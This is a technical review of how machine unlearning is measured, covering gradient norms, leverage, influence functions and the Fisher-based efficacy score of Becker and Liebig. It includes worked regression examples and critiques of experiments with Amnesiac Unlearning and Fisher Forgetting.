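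Computing the scores also takes time, which offsets the savings. Kleiman and colleagues needed 25,537 seconds, about seven hours, on one H100 graphics processor to compute influence on test points for all of CIFAR-10. At 20 seconds saved per request, as in the class-deletion test, recovering that time would take more than 1,200 requests, assuming comparable hardware. They therefore also tried a score that requires almost no extra computation if gradients are already recorded during training. It selects the points whose gradient norm falls close to zero early in training and stays there. These points were better candidates for skipping than those chosen by influence on test points, but worse than those chosen by self-influence.

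## Does a small gradient mean that a point is forgotten or well learned?

Kleiman and colleagues skipped points whose gradient norms stayed near zero, assuming that such points matter little. Other researchers take a small gradient as evidence that the model has learned a point thoroughly. In linear regression, an exact formula for the effect of removing a point shows when each interpretation is right, and why the gradient norm alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

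### The gradient is an error times a sensitivity

Take a model with a single output $f_\theta(x)$ and the squared loss $\frac12(f_\theta(x)-y)^2$. By the chain rule, the per-example gradient is

$$\nabla\ell=(f_\theta(x)-y)\,\nabla f_\theta(x)$$

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. The gradient norm is the size of the error times the length of the sensitivity vector.

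Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has the same structure. The network computes a score $f_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With $y_k=1$ for the labelled class and 0 for the others,

$$\nabla\ell=\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla f_k$$

A classifier that gives the right class a probability of 99% has an error of $-0.01$ for that class, so the gradient is small unless the scores are very sensitive to the parameters. Most classifiers also add an adjustable constant to each score. The derivative of a score with respect to its own constant is 1, so the gradient's entry for that constant equals the error. A gradient norm near zero therefore guarantees that such a classifier fits the point closely, but not that training on the point produced the fit.

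### Two opposite readings

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a large gradient means strong memorisation. They define memorisation strength as how much the parameters change after a point is removed, and estimate it by the norm of the influence function, $\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell\|$. They then drop the inverse Hessian and conclude that memorisation grows with the gradient norm. Images near the boundary between two classes have low confidence and large gradients, so according to a theorem in the appendix they are much more strongly memorised than images the classifier labels confidently. The main text takes the opposite view, describing the confident images as the ones "remembered by the model".

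Their unlearning method sorts the forget set by confidence and trains the model toward a different target for each group. The target is a flattened version of the original prediction for confident images, and the typical prediction for the nearest other class for the rest. On CIFAR-10, this brought accuracy on the forgotten images to 82.25%, against 82.08% on test images. When every forgotten image got the same kind of target, accuracy on them stayed above 95%. These results are a reason to treat the two groups differently, but they aren't evidence of which group the model had retained more strongly.

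*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) also uses the gradient norm as a stand-in for influence. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch. After training, points with noisy labels had larger gradients in networks with batch normalisation than in those without it, which the paper interprets as stronger memorisation. However, a large gradient on a wrong label can also mean that the model has not fitted that label. Part of the difference might also come from the sensitivity factor, which depends on the architecture.

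A small gradient can also mean that a point is well learned. Each gradient step on a point tends to lower its loss, so an unusually small loss or gradient is a sign that the model was trained on that point. Membership tests that use a loss threshold rely on this.

### What leverage adds

Linear regression predicts $\hat y_i=x_i^\top\theta$ for an input $x_i$, and its gradient is $e_ix_i$, where $e_i=\hat y_i-y_i$ is the residual. The missing quantity is the leverage:

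$$h_i=x_i^\top\Big(\sum_j x_jx_j^\top\Big)^{-1}x_i$$

The sum in brackets is $n$ times the Hessian. If the label $y_i$ is raised by one unit and the model is refitted, the prediction at $x_i$ rises by the leverage $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes it as a measure of whether $x_i$ is an outlier among the inputs. According to *Influence Sketching* (2016), leverage is large for an input that lies far from most of the data, with much of its length along directions in which the data vary little.

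The effect of removing a point follows from a short argument. Let $r_i$ be the residual at point $i$ of a model retrained without it. Now put the point back, but with its label changed to exactly what the retrained model predicts. The retrained model fits this altered point perfectly and already minimises the loss on all the others, so refitting leaves it as it was. Restoring the true label changes the label by $-r_i$, which moves the prediction by $-h_ir_i$. The residual after training on the true point is therefore $e_i=r_i-h_ir_i$, and

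$$r_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},\qquad r_i-e_i=\frac{h_ie_i}{1-h_i}$$

The second expression is the change in the point's own prediction when it leaves the training data.

So $r_i$ is the error the model would make without the point. Training on the point removes a fraction $h_i$ of that error, and only the remaining fraction, $1-h_i$, enters the gradient. The first reading is right when two points have the same leverage, because the one with the larger residual then has the larger effect. The second reading is right when the model would be equally wrong about both points without training on them, because the one with the larger effect then has the smaller residual. Real training points differ both in leverage and in how wrong the model would be without them, so neither reading can be relied on to rank them.

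*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the same identity to analyse membership inference. Squaring the identity shows that training on a point multiplies its loss by $(1-h_i)^2$. For Gaussian data with many more points than parameters, the paper derives that the best test using a point's loss compares that loss with a threshold. The threshold differs between points because it depends on the point's leverage and on how well the true relation between inputs and labels predicts its label.

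### Two points that the gradient norm ranks wrongly

Consider a regression with two parameters. Point A has input $(1,0)$ and label 2. The only other point that involves the first parameter has input $(0.1,0)$ and label 0. Point B has input $(0,1)$ and label 0.56, and nine other points share its input but have label 0. The inputs of A and B both have length 1, so their gradient norms equal the sizes of their residuals. The table gives rounded sizes without signs:

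| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage $h$ | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Gradient norm | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Change in own prediction, full-data influence function ($he$) | 0.0198 | 0.05 |
| True change in own prediction ($he/(1-h)$) | 1.98 | 0.056 |
| Rise in own loss, self-influence ($he^2$) | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| True rise in own loss | 2.0 | 0.029 |

The trained model predicts 1.98 for A, but it would predict 0 if it had not trained on A. For B it predicts 0.056, close to what it would predict after training on only the other nine points. The gradient norm scores B 25 times as high as A, although removing A changes the prediction for A about 36 times as much as removing B changes the prediction for B. The full-data influence function and self-influence also wrongly rank B above A. This is also a counterexample to the definition by Li and colleagues, since the influence function ranks the points wrongly even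 with the inverse Hessian.

The error comes from the Hessian. A supplies nearly all the curvature in its direction (1 out of 1.01), and the full-data formula still includes that curvature after A is removed. The retain-set version from the previous section subtracts it before inverting. This changes the factor multiplying the residual from $h$ to $h/(1-h)$, which is 99 for A and 0.11 for B. Multiplying by the residuals gives 1.98 and 0.056, the exact changes in prediction. The loss must still be computed at the new prediction, because the usual first-order step, which multiplies the parameter change by the old gradient, predicts a rise of only 0.04 in A's loss instead of 2.0.

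In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that influence functions can choose the wrong point as the most influential in a linear model because they leave out the factor $1/(1-h)$. This can happen even when their estimates correlate well with the true effects overall. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers had widely regarded influence functions as accurate for linear models.

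But correcting each point separately doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. Hu and colleagues also prove that removing all $c$ copies of a point has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one, where $h$ is the leverage of each copy. In the earlier example of two identical points and a weak penalty, each copy has a leverage of 0.476, so removing both has 22 times the effect of removing one. For a whole forget set, the exact calculation has to subtract the curvature of all its points together.

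The correction improves estimates on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regression on fixed features from images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points and refitted. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal, while estimates that used a leave-one-out Hessian for each point stayed close to it. In this kind of model, the correction amounts to dividing by $1-h$ and adds almost no computation. The two estimates agreed when points far outnumbered parameters or when the penalty on the parameters was strong. This fits the theory, because in least squares without a penalty the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so they are small on average only when there are many more points than parameters.

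Cross-entropy can also give a small gradient for a point that the model depends on heavily. Suppose only one training image affects a parameter $\theta$, its loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, and a small penalty $0.0005\,\theta^2$ pulls $\theta$ toward 0. Training ends at $\theta\approx5.2$, where the classifier gives the right label a probability of 99.5% and the gradient norm is about 0.005. Retraining without the image would leave $\theta$ at 0 and the probability at 50%, but the full-data influence function predicts that $\theta$ will fall by only 0.84. A classifier could be just as confident about a second image because hundreds of similar images share its label, and removing that image would change almost nothing.

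### When the fit is perfect

Large networks often fit their training data almost exactly. The example approaches this case as the other point's input in A's direction shrinks. When that input falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, A's gradient norm falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 and then to 0.000002, but the model retrained without A still misses A's label by 2. This is because $1-h$ shrinks at the same rate as the gradient norm, so their ratio stays the same.

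Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, study this limit for kernel regression, which predicts by combining the training labels according to how similar the inputs are. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between training inputs, $Y$ the labels and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty. The leave-one-out residual is again the ordinary residual divided by one minus a leverage. Writing out both parts, with the residual as label minus prediction, gives

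$$\frac{\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}Y]_i}{\lambda\,[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels, so the ratio has a finite limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided $K$ has an inverse. Very wide networks trained in small steps behave approximately like such a regression, so Bachmann and colleagues apply the formula to deep learning.

In ordinary regression with at least as many parameters as points, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and the standard choice is the one closest to zero. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, prove that with this choice, removing points projects the parameters onto the space spanned by the remaining inputs. The model loses any part of the parameters that only the removed points supported. Every training residual is zero before and after the removal, so the gradients don't distinguish a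 point that shaped the model from a redundant one.

At a perfect fit, the gradient norm and self-influence are zero for every training point. Using a different inverse Hessian does not change this, because any finite matrix multiplied by a zero gradient gives zero. Near a perfect fit, the leave-one-out estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the residual. With a leverage of 0.99, the correction multiplies any such error by 100. If training stops slightly early and leaves A with a residual of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the estimated leave-one-out residual becomes 3 instead of 2.

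### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, extend the product of error and leverage to other models. They treat training as Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single setting. Each training point multiplies this distribution by its likelihood, meaning how probable the parameters make its label, so dividing by the likelihood removes the point. For Gaussians and related families, one can describe a distribution by coordinates $\lambda$, called natural parameters, in which division becomes subtraction. The likelihoods in a neural network don't have this convenient form, so Nickl and colleagues replace them with the approximations implicit in a training step:

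$$\hat\lambda_{-F}-\lambda=\rho\sum_{j\in F}\tilde g_j(\lambda)$$

Here $\hat\lambda_{-F}$ is the estimate after removing the forget set $F$, and $\rho$ is a step size, often set to 1. The natural gradient $\tilde g_j$ is the gradient of point $j$'s expected loss, rescaled by an inverse Fisher information matrix that accounts for how the coordinates affect the distribution. The equation estimates the effect of removing $F$ by reversing a training step on its points.

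For linear regression, this gives the exact leave-one-out result. With a Gaussian centred on a network's trained parameters, the derivative version gives the ordinary influence function. Plain gradient descent corresponds to using the gradient itself, without a Hessian. Nickl and colleagues therefore recommend matching the measure to the training algorithm by using whatever rescaling of gradients that algorithm already applies.

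Substituting the error-times-sensitivity form of the gradient into the Gaussian version gives the estimated change in a point's own output:

$$f_i(\theta_{-i})-f_i(\theta)\approx v_ie_i,\qquad v_i=\frac1n\,\nabla f_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla f_i$$

The prediction variance $v_i$ measures how much the output at this input varies across parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. In linear regression with unit noise, it equals the leverage.

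This uncertainty is about the parameters and differs from the uncertainty in a class probability. A classifier may give an image a 50% chance of being a cat because thousands of similar images have mixed labels. The data then determine its output precisely, $v_i$ is small, and removing the image changes little. It may also give 50% because the training set contains almost nothing like the image, in which case $v_i$ is large. The error is 0.5 in both cases. Li and colleagues infer strong memorisation from low confidence, which takes account of the error but not this variance.

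The variance alone does not determine the effect of removing a point either. A photograph may be unlike any other in the training set and still have a label that a model trained on the rest of the data would predict correctly. In linear regression, removing such a point would change nothing, because training on it corrected no error. A wrong label among a thousand near-copies with correct labels produces a large error, but removing it has little effect because the copies largely determine the model's output.

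The result also depends on which model supplies the two factors. Training on A reduces the error at A from 2 to 0.02 and the variance from 99 to 0.99. The true change is 1.98, which equals the variance without A times the error with A ($99\times0.02$), or the variance with A times the error without A ($0.99\times2$). Taking both factors from the trained model counts the reduction twice and gives 0.0198. Nickl and colleagues do this in their practical estimates because computing a separate matrix for each removal would take a lot of computation. These estimates therefore have the same fault as the full-data influence function and would rank A below B.

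### How well the product works in deep networks

Nickl and colleagues compared their estimates with actual removals for three image classifiers, the largest of which had 895,000 parameters. They removed 1,000 randomly chosen examples one at a time from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 100 from CIFAR-10. The estimates ranked examples in roughly the same order as the true changes in prediction. Most examples had almost no effect, and the few with large effects were often ambiguous or possibly mislabelled. However, each new model started from the original's trained parameters and trained for another 200 to 300 passes over the data. Bae and colleagues found that estimates can agree with continued training but hardly at all with retraining from scratch, so we can infer little about the latter from these results.

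Nickl and colleagues checked their estimates during training by using them to predict test loss, and the results depended heavily on how the Hessian was approximated. A diagonal approximation worked badly for networks trained with ordinary gradient descent. A Kronecker-factored approximation did better but needed a carefully chosen damping term, and both got worse when the network overfitted. An optimiser that builds up its own variance estimates gave predictions closest to the actual test loss. However, its variances depend on a starting value, which Nickl and colleagues chose from four candidates because it predicted test loss well. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the sizes of the estimates are right.

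Dorseuil and colleagues tested how well the combination of error and leverage predicts a different quantity, each training point's exposure to a strong membership inference test that uses 200 reference models. They computed leverage only in the last layer, where a network is linear in its parameters. For six of their eight settings, the table gives the percentage of the 1% most exposed points that are among the 5% of points with the highest scores. Random scores would give 5%.

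| Data and model | Loss | Gradient norm | Error and leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 28.2 | 5.3 | 28.8 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layer trained | 10.7 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| House prices, small network | 52.2 | 22.5 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7 | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5 | 12.3 | 36.8 |
| Blood cells, last layer trained | 74.3 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

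The gradient norm did worse than the plain loss in five of these six settings, and for the fully trained BERT it was no better than chance. Adding leverage helped most on house prices and the CIFAR images. It did not help for BERT with only the last layer trained, and Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that this model had learned very little.

The scores in the last column include the factor $1/(1-h)$. Leaving it out changed the results only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from including leverage at all. Cases as extreme as A therefore probably had little effect on these rankings. Last-layer leverage treats the features from earlier layers as fixed, although the point being scored may have helped shape them. Dorseuil and colleagues also computed influence through the whole network in two settings, and it was slower and less accurate than the last-layer version.

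## What does the Fisher-based unlearning score measure, and what happened when it was tested?

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, warned that accuracy and privacy attacks do not measure how much information a model retains about deleted data, and they knew of no method that did. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed one, the efficacy score. The score is the reciprocal of the mean squared gradient norm of the forgotten points, and a lower score should mean better forgetting. Becker and Liebig thus treat a small gradient as a sign that the model has learned a point well and still retains it. They derive the score from the Fisher information matrix, but the derivation does not support their claim that a lower score means better forgetting.

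### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ to each label $y$ of an input $x$, and the usual loss is $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$. The Fisher information matrix describes how sharply these probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. Averaged over $m$ inputs, it is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x_i)}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x_i)^\top\right]$$

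The expectation is over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the formula does not use the observed labels. For the common losses, this matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix used in influence functions, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. It is therefore a reasonable description of curvature.

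The empirical Fisher uses the observed label instead. With $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$ for the per-example gradient,

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\,g_i^\top$$

Despite its name, this is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the training labels are not drawn from the model's predictions. Confusingly, some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the first formula.

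In the earlier example of nine 0s and one 10, the empirical Fisher is nine times the true Fisher information. The loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$ corresponds to a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance 1, for which the true Fisher information is 1 whatever the data are. The empirical Fisher is the mean squared error, which is 9 at the trained value $\theta=1$ because the data vary much more than the model assumes. If the dataset held a single number, the model would fit it exactly and the empirical Fisher would be 0, while the true one would still be 1.

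According to Kunstner and colleagues, the matrices agree at a minimum of the loss when the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Deep networks rarely meet these conditions. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has an empirical Fisher close to zero even where the loss is curved.

The difference between the true and empirical Fisher matters for measuring forgetting in classification. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the observed label a probability $p$, and let $s$ be the sensitivity of its output to the parameters. A single point then contributes $p(1-p)\|s\|^2$ to the sum of the true Fisher's diagonal and $(1-p)^2\|s\|^2$ to that of the empirical Fisher. At $p=0.99$, the factors multiplying $\|s\|^2$ are 0.0099 and 0.0001. At $p=0.01$, where the classifier is confidently wrong, they are 0.0099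 and 0.98. The true Fisher's factor is the same in both cases because it depends on how confident the classifier is, not on whether it is right.

### From the matrix to the score

Each diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher is the average square of one component of the gradient. Adding up the diagonal gives the Fisher trace:

$$\operatorname{tr}\hat{\mathcal{I}}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_k g_{ik}^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|g_i\|^2$$

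This is the mean squared gradient norm. Becker and Liebig compute it on the forget set $F$ and take the reciprocal:

$$\text{efficacy}(\theta;F)=\frac{1}{\operatorname{tr}\hat{\mathcal{I}}_F(\theta)}$$

If every gradient is zero, the score is infinite. Computing the score doesn't require building the matrix, retraining a model or training an attack, but it does require a separate gradient for each forgotten point. Becker and Liebig also derive an upper bound that takes less computation and preserved the ordering of the scores in their tests. They measure running time and accuracy on the retained data separately from the score, because a combined number could improve without any forgetting.

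For the number 10 in the example, retraining moves $\theta$ from 1 to 0 and the squared gradient from 81 to 100, so the score falls from 0.0123 to 0.01, as intended. A score built on the true Fisher would be 1 before and after retraining. The score responds to forgetting here only because it uses the empirical Fisher, which Becker and Liebig adopted as an approximation to save computation. Saving computation was not a strong reason to prefer it, since Kunstner and colleagues point out that one can estimate the true Fisher with the same amount of computation by drawing one label per input from the model.

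Becker and Liebig use the empirical Fisher in place of the true one and cite *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) for the approximation, but that paper calls the empirical Fisher considerably less useful.

### Information or uncertainty?

Becker and Liebig interpret the trace both as the amount of information the parameters carry about the data and as epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to limited data. They describe this uncertainty as how much the parameters could vary while describing the data equally well. They argue that forgetting should reduce the information and increase the uncertainty, but the trace cannot fall and rise at the same time. A lower score is better and means a higher trace, so only the interpretation as uncertainty fits the score. If the trace measured information, the model that kept the most information would get the best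 score.

However, the uncertainty interpretation conflicts with the usual Bayesian result, in which more Fisher information means less uncertainty. For example, if we estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from $n$ observations, with no prior preference for any value, the total Fisher information is $n$ and the variance of the estimate is $1/n$. With 100 observations, the information is 100 and the standard deviation is 0.1. More generally, with enough data and a well-behaved model, the uncertainty about the parameters is approximately given by the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

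One of the unlearning methods in Becker and Liebig's experiment, Fisher Forgetting, relies on this inverse relation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) describes the method, which adds random noise to the parameters to hide the difference between the original model and a retrained one. It adds the most noise where the Fisher information on the retained data is smallest, because those parameters can change without making the model worse.

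What makes the score move in the intended direction is simpler. The per-example gradient is an error times a sensitivity, so the trace rises when the model fits the forgotten points worse. The score is therefore a measure of fit, weighted by sensitivity. In the regression example from the previous section, it corrects the gradient norm's worst mistake and makes another. Point A was the isolated point, and point B shared its input with nine neighbours that all had label 0:

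| | A | B | One of B's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the trained model | 2,550 | 3.9 | 319 |
| Score after retraining without the point | 0.25 | 3.2 | 258 |
| First score divided by second | 10,201 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| True change in own prediction | 1.98 | 0.056 | 0.006 |

The score correctly ranks A as the point the model retains most strongly. But it ranks the neighbour far above B, even though removing the neighbour has about a ninth of the effect of removing B. The neighbour scores high because the model fits it well, but the model would fit it almost as well without training on it.

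Dividing by the score after retraining removes this error. In linear regression, the leave-one-out formula gives a ratio of exactly $1/(1-h)^2$, where $h$ is the point's leverage. Because the ratio depends only on leverage, a point no longer looks retained just because it is easy, but the ratio still does not give the size of the change in prediction. Computing it also requires the retrained model, which the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

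Becker and Liebig say the optimal score is 0, but acknowledge that even a retrained model would usually not reach it because it generalises from the remaining data. They recommend using the score to compare unlearning methods, and treat lower scores as better. But a method can push the score below the retrained model's value, and Golatkar and colleagues show why this is undesirable. When they trained a network on random labels for the images to be forgotten, its predictions for those images became about as uncertain as guessing. A retrained network's predictions were less uncertain, so the excess uncertainty revealed which images someone had tried to remove.

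### How Amnesiac Unlearning and Fisher Forgetting work

Amnesiac Unlearning comes from Graves and colleagues. During training, the model's owner records which points each batch contained and the parameter update $\Delta_b$ that it caused. To forget $F$, the owner subtracts every update from a batch that included a forgotten point:

$$\theta'=\theta-\sum_{b\,:\,b\cap F\neq\emptyset}\Delta_b$$

Subtracting these updates also removes what the other points in those batches contributed. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not equivalent to a retrained model, because the later updates depended on the subtracted ones. In their tests, accuracy changed little when they undid up to 1% of the batches. Beyond that it dropped quickly, and they restored it with a little further training.

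Fisher Forgetting balances two costs. For a single parameter with curvature $b$, noise of variance $v$ raises the loss on the retained data by about $\frac12bv$. The noise has to cover a gap between the original and the retrained parameter, which Golatkar and colleagues model as random with variance $\sigma^2$. The part of the gap that remains detectable shrinks as $\sigma^2/(2v)$. Giving that part a weight $\lambda$ and minimising the sum yields

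$$v=\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/b}$$

The standard deviation of the noise is therefore proportional to $b^{-1/4}$, so a parameter with 10,000 times less curvature receives ten times as much noise. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replace the curvature with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. They use the true Fisher, with labels drawn from the model.

### The experiment

Becker and Liebig trained small networks with five fully connected layers on MNIST digits and on greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. To save memory and running time, they used only the first 100 images of each class (1,000 per dataset). They trained 20 networks on each dataset from different random starting values. They then removed 1, 10, 25, 50, 80 or all 100 images of one class from each network. The class was the digit 3 for MNIST and class 8 for CIFAR-10.

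They applied retraining, Fisher Forgetting and Amnesiac Unlearning 240 times each. Retraining reused the original starting values and settings. They also ran a membership inference attack from a standard software package and averaged its estimated probability of membership over the forgotten images.

The experiment tested whether unlearning always lowers the efficacy score on the forgotten data, and whether a lower score always means a less successful attack.

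### What happened to accuracy

The original MNIST networks labelled every training image correctly, and 87% of the test images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after unlearning:

| Share of the class forgotten | Retraining, forgotten images | Amnesiac Unlearning, forgotten images | Amnesiac Unlearning, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 10% | 100 | 0 | 19 |
| 25% | 96 | 0 | 16 |
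| 50% | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| 80% | 57 | 0 | 12 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 13 |

As expected, the retrained networks still recognised most forgotten 3s as long as enough other 3s remained in the training data, but recognised none once the whole class was removed. Their accuracy on the retained images stayed at 100%.

Fisher Forgetting did not change accuracy on the forgotten, retained or test images, even when it was supposed to remove the whole class. Becker and Liebig attribute this to the published implementation, which clips the values of the Fisher approximation. Golatkar and colleagues, however, used the method to remove a class from a CIFAR-10 network and raised the error on that class from 0% to 100%, with an error of 2.6% on the retained images.

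After Amnesiac Unlearning removed ten or more images, the classifiers labelled at most 19% of the retained images correctly, when guessing would give about 10%. The batch size probably explains this. With 1,000 images in batches of 32, each image appears in one batch per pass, or about 3% of all updates, which is three times the limit that Graves and colleagues found safe. If the batches were shuffled, ten images would affect about 28% of the updates and the whole class about 97%. The formula that Becker and Liebig applied includes no further training to repair the damage.

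The CIFAR-10 networks classified poorly from the start, with about 55% accuracy on the retained training images and 26% on test images. Amnesiac Unlearning reduced their accuracy to chance after removing a single image. Becker and Liebig report the same pattern of scores as on MNIST, but these networks fitted their data so poorly that the agreement adds little evidence.

### What happened to the score

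Training raised the efficacy score on the class to be forgotten, and unlearning lowered it in nearly every case with more than one image.

Scores for single images ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$, which corresponds to gradient norms between about 3,000 and 0.0000003. The range is so wide partly because the score is the reciprocal of an average, which the largest gradients dominate. If 99 images have a squared gradient norm of $10^{-6}$ and one has a squared norm of 1, the score of the whole set is about 100, while the score of any of the 99 alone is a million. Sets of many images usually contain a few that the network fits badly, so their scores are lower and more stable. The score is therefore least reliable for a request to delete a single image.

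Retraining and Fisher Forgetting hardly changed the score of the single image. For the retrained MNIST networks, this result may well be correct, because all 20 labelled the image correctly without having trained on it. Amnesiac Unlearning sometimes raised the score above that of the original network.

As the share of forgotten images grew, the scores after retraining and Fisher Forgetting fell. The original networks' scores were also lower on average for larger sets, before any unlearning, which makes the trend weaker evidence of an unlearning effect. Set size may explain the whole trend for Fisher Forgetting, since the method lowered the score only slightly at every share. The score was consistent with accuracy in this case, since by both measures the method had done almost nothing. Retraining had an effect beyond that of set size, as the falling accuracy on the forgotten images confirms.

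With Amnesiac Unlearning, the scores instead rose as the number of forgotten images grew, though they were lower than those of the original networks. Becker and Liebig add that subtracting the updates for all the images together gives the same result as subtracting them one image at a time. The score would therefore get worse over the course of deleting a class in several steps.

### The comparison with membership inference

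All three methods lowered the attack's average membership probability, and forgetting more images lowered it further. After retraining and Fisher Forgetting, high efficacy scores were associated with high membership probabilities, as Becker and Liebig had predicted. After Amnesiac Unlearning, the relation was reversed. Individual images had very different scores but similar membership probabilities.

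These relations may come from the design of the experiment. The membership probability fell with the share of forgotten images under every method, while the score fell under two methods and rose under the third. Comparing the two quantities across shares would produce the reported pattern even if the score contained no information about how exposed the images were. A better test would keep the forget set fixed and check whether networks with lower scores also resist the attack better. The attack was also the lenient kind, which applies one rule to all points.

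Becker and Liebig rejected both hypotheses because of the results for Amnesiac Unlearning. Each hypothesis contained the word "always", so one counterexample was enough to refute it. They still consider the results for retraining and Fisher Forgetting promising.

### Does the direction of the parameter change explain the failure?

Becker and Liebig attribute the different outcomes to the direction each method moves the parameters. Retraining produces the retrained model by definition, and Fisher Forgetting is meant to blur the difference between its result and that model. Amnesiac Unlearning moves the network back toward its random starting values. They conclude that the score is useful for methods that move toward the retrained model, and that other methods may need other measures.

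Amnesiac Unlearning does restore the network's starting values exactly if every batch contains a forgotten image, because it then subtracts all the updates. But an untrained network has retained nothing about any image, so a measure of retention should not score it worse than a network in which many updates remain. The rising scores are evidence that the efficacy score measures something other than retention.

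The difference in score between an untrained network and a broken one probably comes from sensitivity, meaning how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. A ten-class network that spreads its probability evenly has a squared error of 0.9 across its outputs, while one that is certain of a wrong class has a squared error of 2. The errors can therefore explain only about a factor of two. Any larger difference must come from sensitivity, which depends on the sizes of weights and activations as well as on the image.

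Fisher Forgetting gives the explanation little support, because the version tested adds random noise with no preferred direction and barely changed the networks. Retraining was the only method that both forgot the images and produced a working classifier. Amnesiac Unlearning differed from retraining in direction, but it also destroyed the classifier, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A fairer test would have followed Graves and colleagues' recommendation to undo fewer than 1% of the updates and then repair the network.

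Restricting the score to methods that move toward the retrained model also creates a practical problem, because an evaluator who already knew that a method did this would have less need for a score. Comparing the score with a reference value would avoid the problem. When the forgotten images are a random sample of a class, the reference is the average squared gradient norm on new images of that class. A few large gradients can dominate that average, so the comparison would need many images.

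### Later use of the score

Later benchmarks and surveys have mostly not used the score. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compares 23 unlearning methods, including Fisher Forgetting and Amnesiac Unlearning, using 11 measures. These cover accuracy, five versions of membership inference, the distance to a retrained model's parameters, and efficiency, but none is based on the Fisher matrix. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, relies on a strong membership test tailored to each point.

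*Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues, lists four kinds of evidence that a method worked: the time needed to relearn the data, similarity to a retrained model, accuracy on the forgotten data and theoretical guarantees. The efficacy score is not among them. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attacks as the common way to verify unlearning and still calls for a unified criterion. An Alignment Forum post, *machine unlearning evaluations as interpretability*, lists epistemic uncertainty as a possible measure but suggests that it may require too much computation. Becker and Liebig had given its low computational demands as one of their main arguments for it.

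Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*, call Becker and Liebig's paper the closest to their own work, but object that uncertainty about parameters does not directly address how confident the model's predictions are after unlearning. They instead use conformal prediction, which gives each image a set of plausible labels. The set includes every label whose probability passes a threshold, which is chosen using images the model has never seen so that the set should contain the right label about 95% of the time. Their measure is the share of sets that contain the right label divided by the average set size. A low value indicates that the model can no longer narrow down the answer.

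A retrained network does not reach zero on this measure either. In one CIFAR-10 test, it misclassified 431 of the forgotten images, but the right label was still in the set for 132 of them. Shi and colleagues therefore use two standards. If the goal is to protect privacy, the value should be close to a retrained model's. If the goal is to remove a bias or outdated information, a lower value is better, regardless of the retrained model's value.

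## How can a bound replace a separate gradient for every point?

Becker and Liebig's efficacy score requires the length of every forgotten point's gradient, but standard software returns only the average gradient of a batch, so they also derive a bound that needs only the average. The bound is correct but can be far from the score, and for networks like theirs the exact score takes hardly more computation. The bound also gives only a minimum for gradient size, so it cannot show that a point has little influence.

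### Why software returns only the average

Automatic differentiation computes gradients by running a batch of points through the network and then working backwards from their losses to the parameters. Roulet and Agarwala (2025), in *Per-example Gradients*, point out that the points stay separate through nearly all of this calculation. The software generally merges their contributions only in the last operation for each set of weights, and it never stores the separate gradients.

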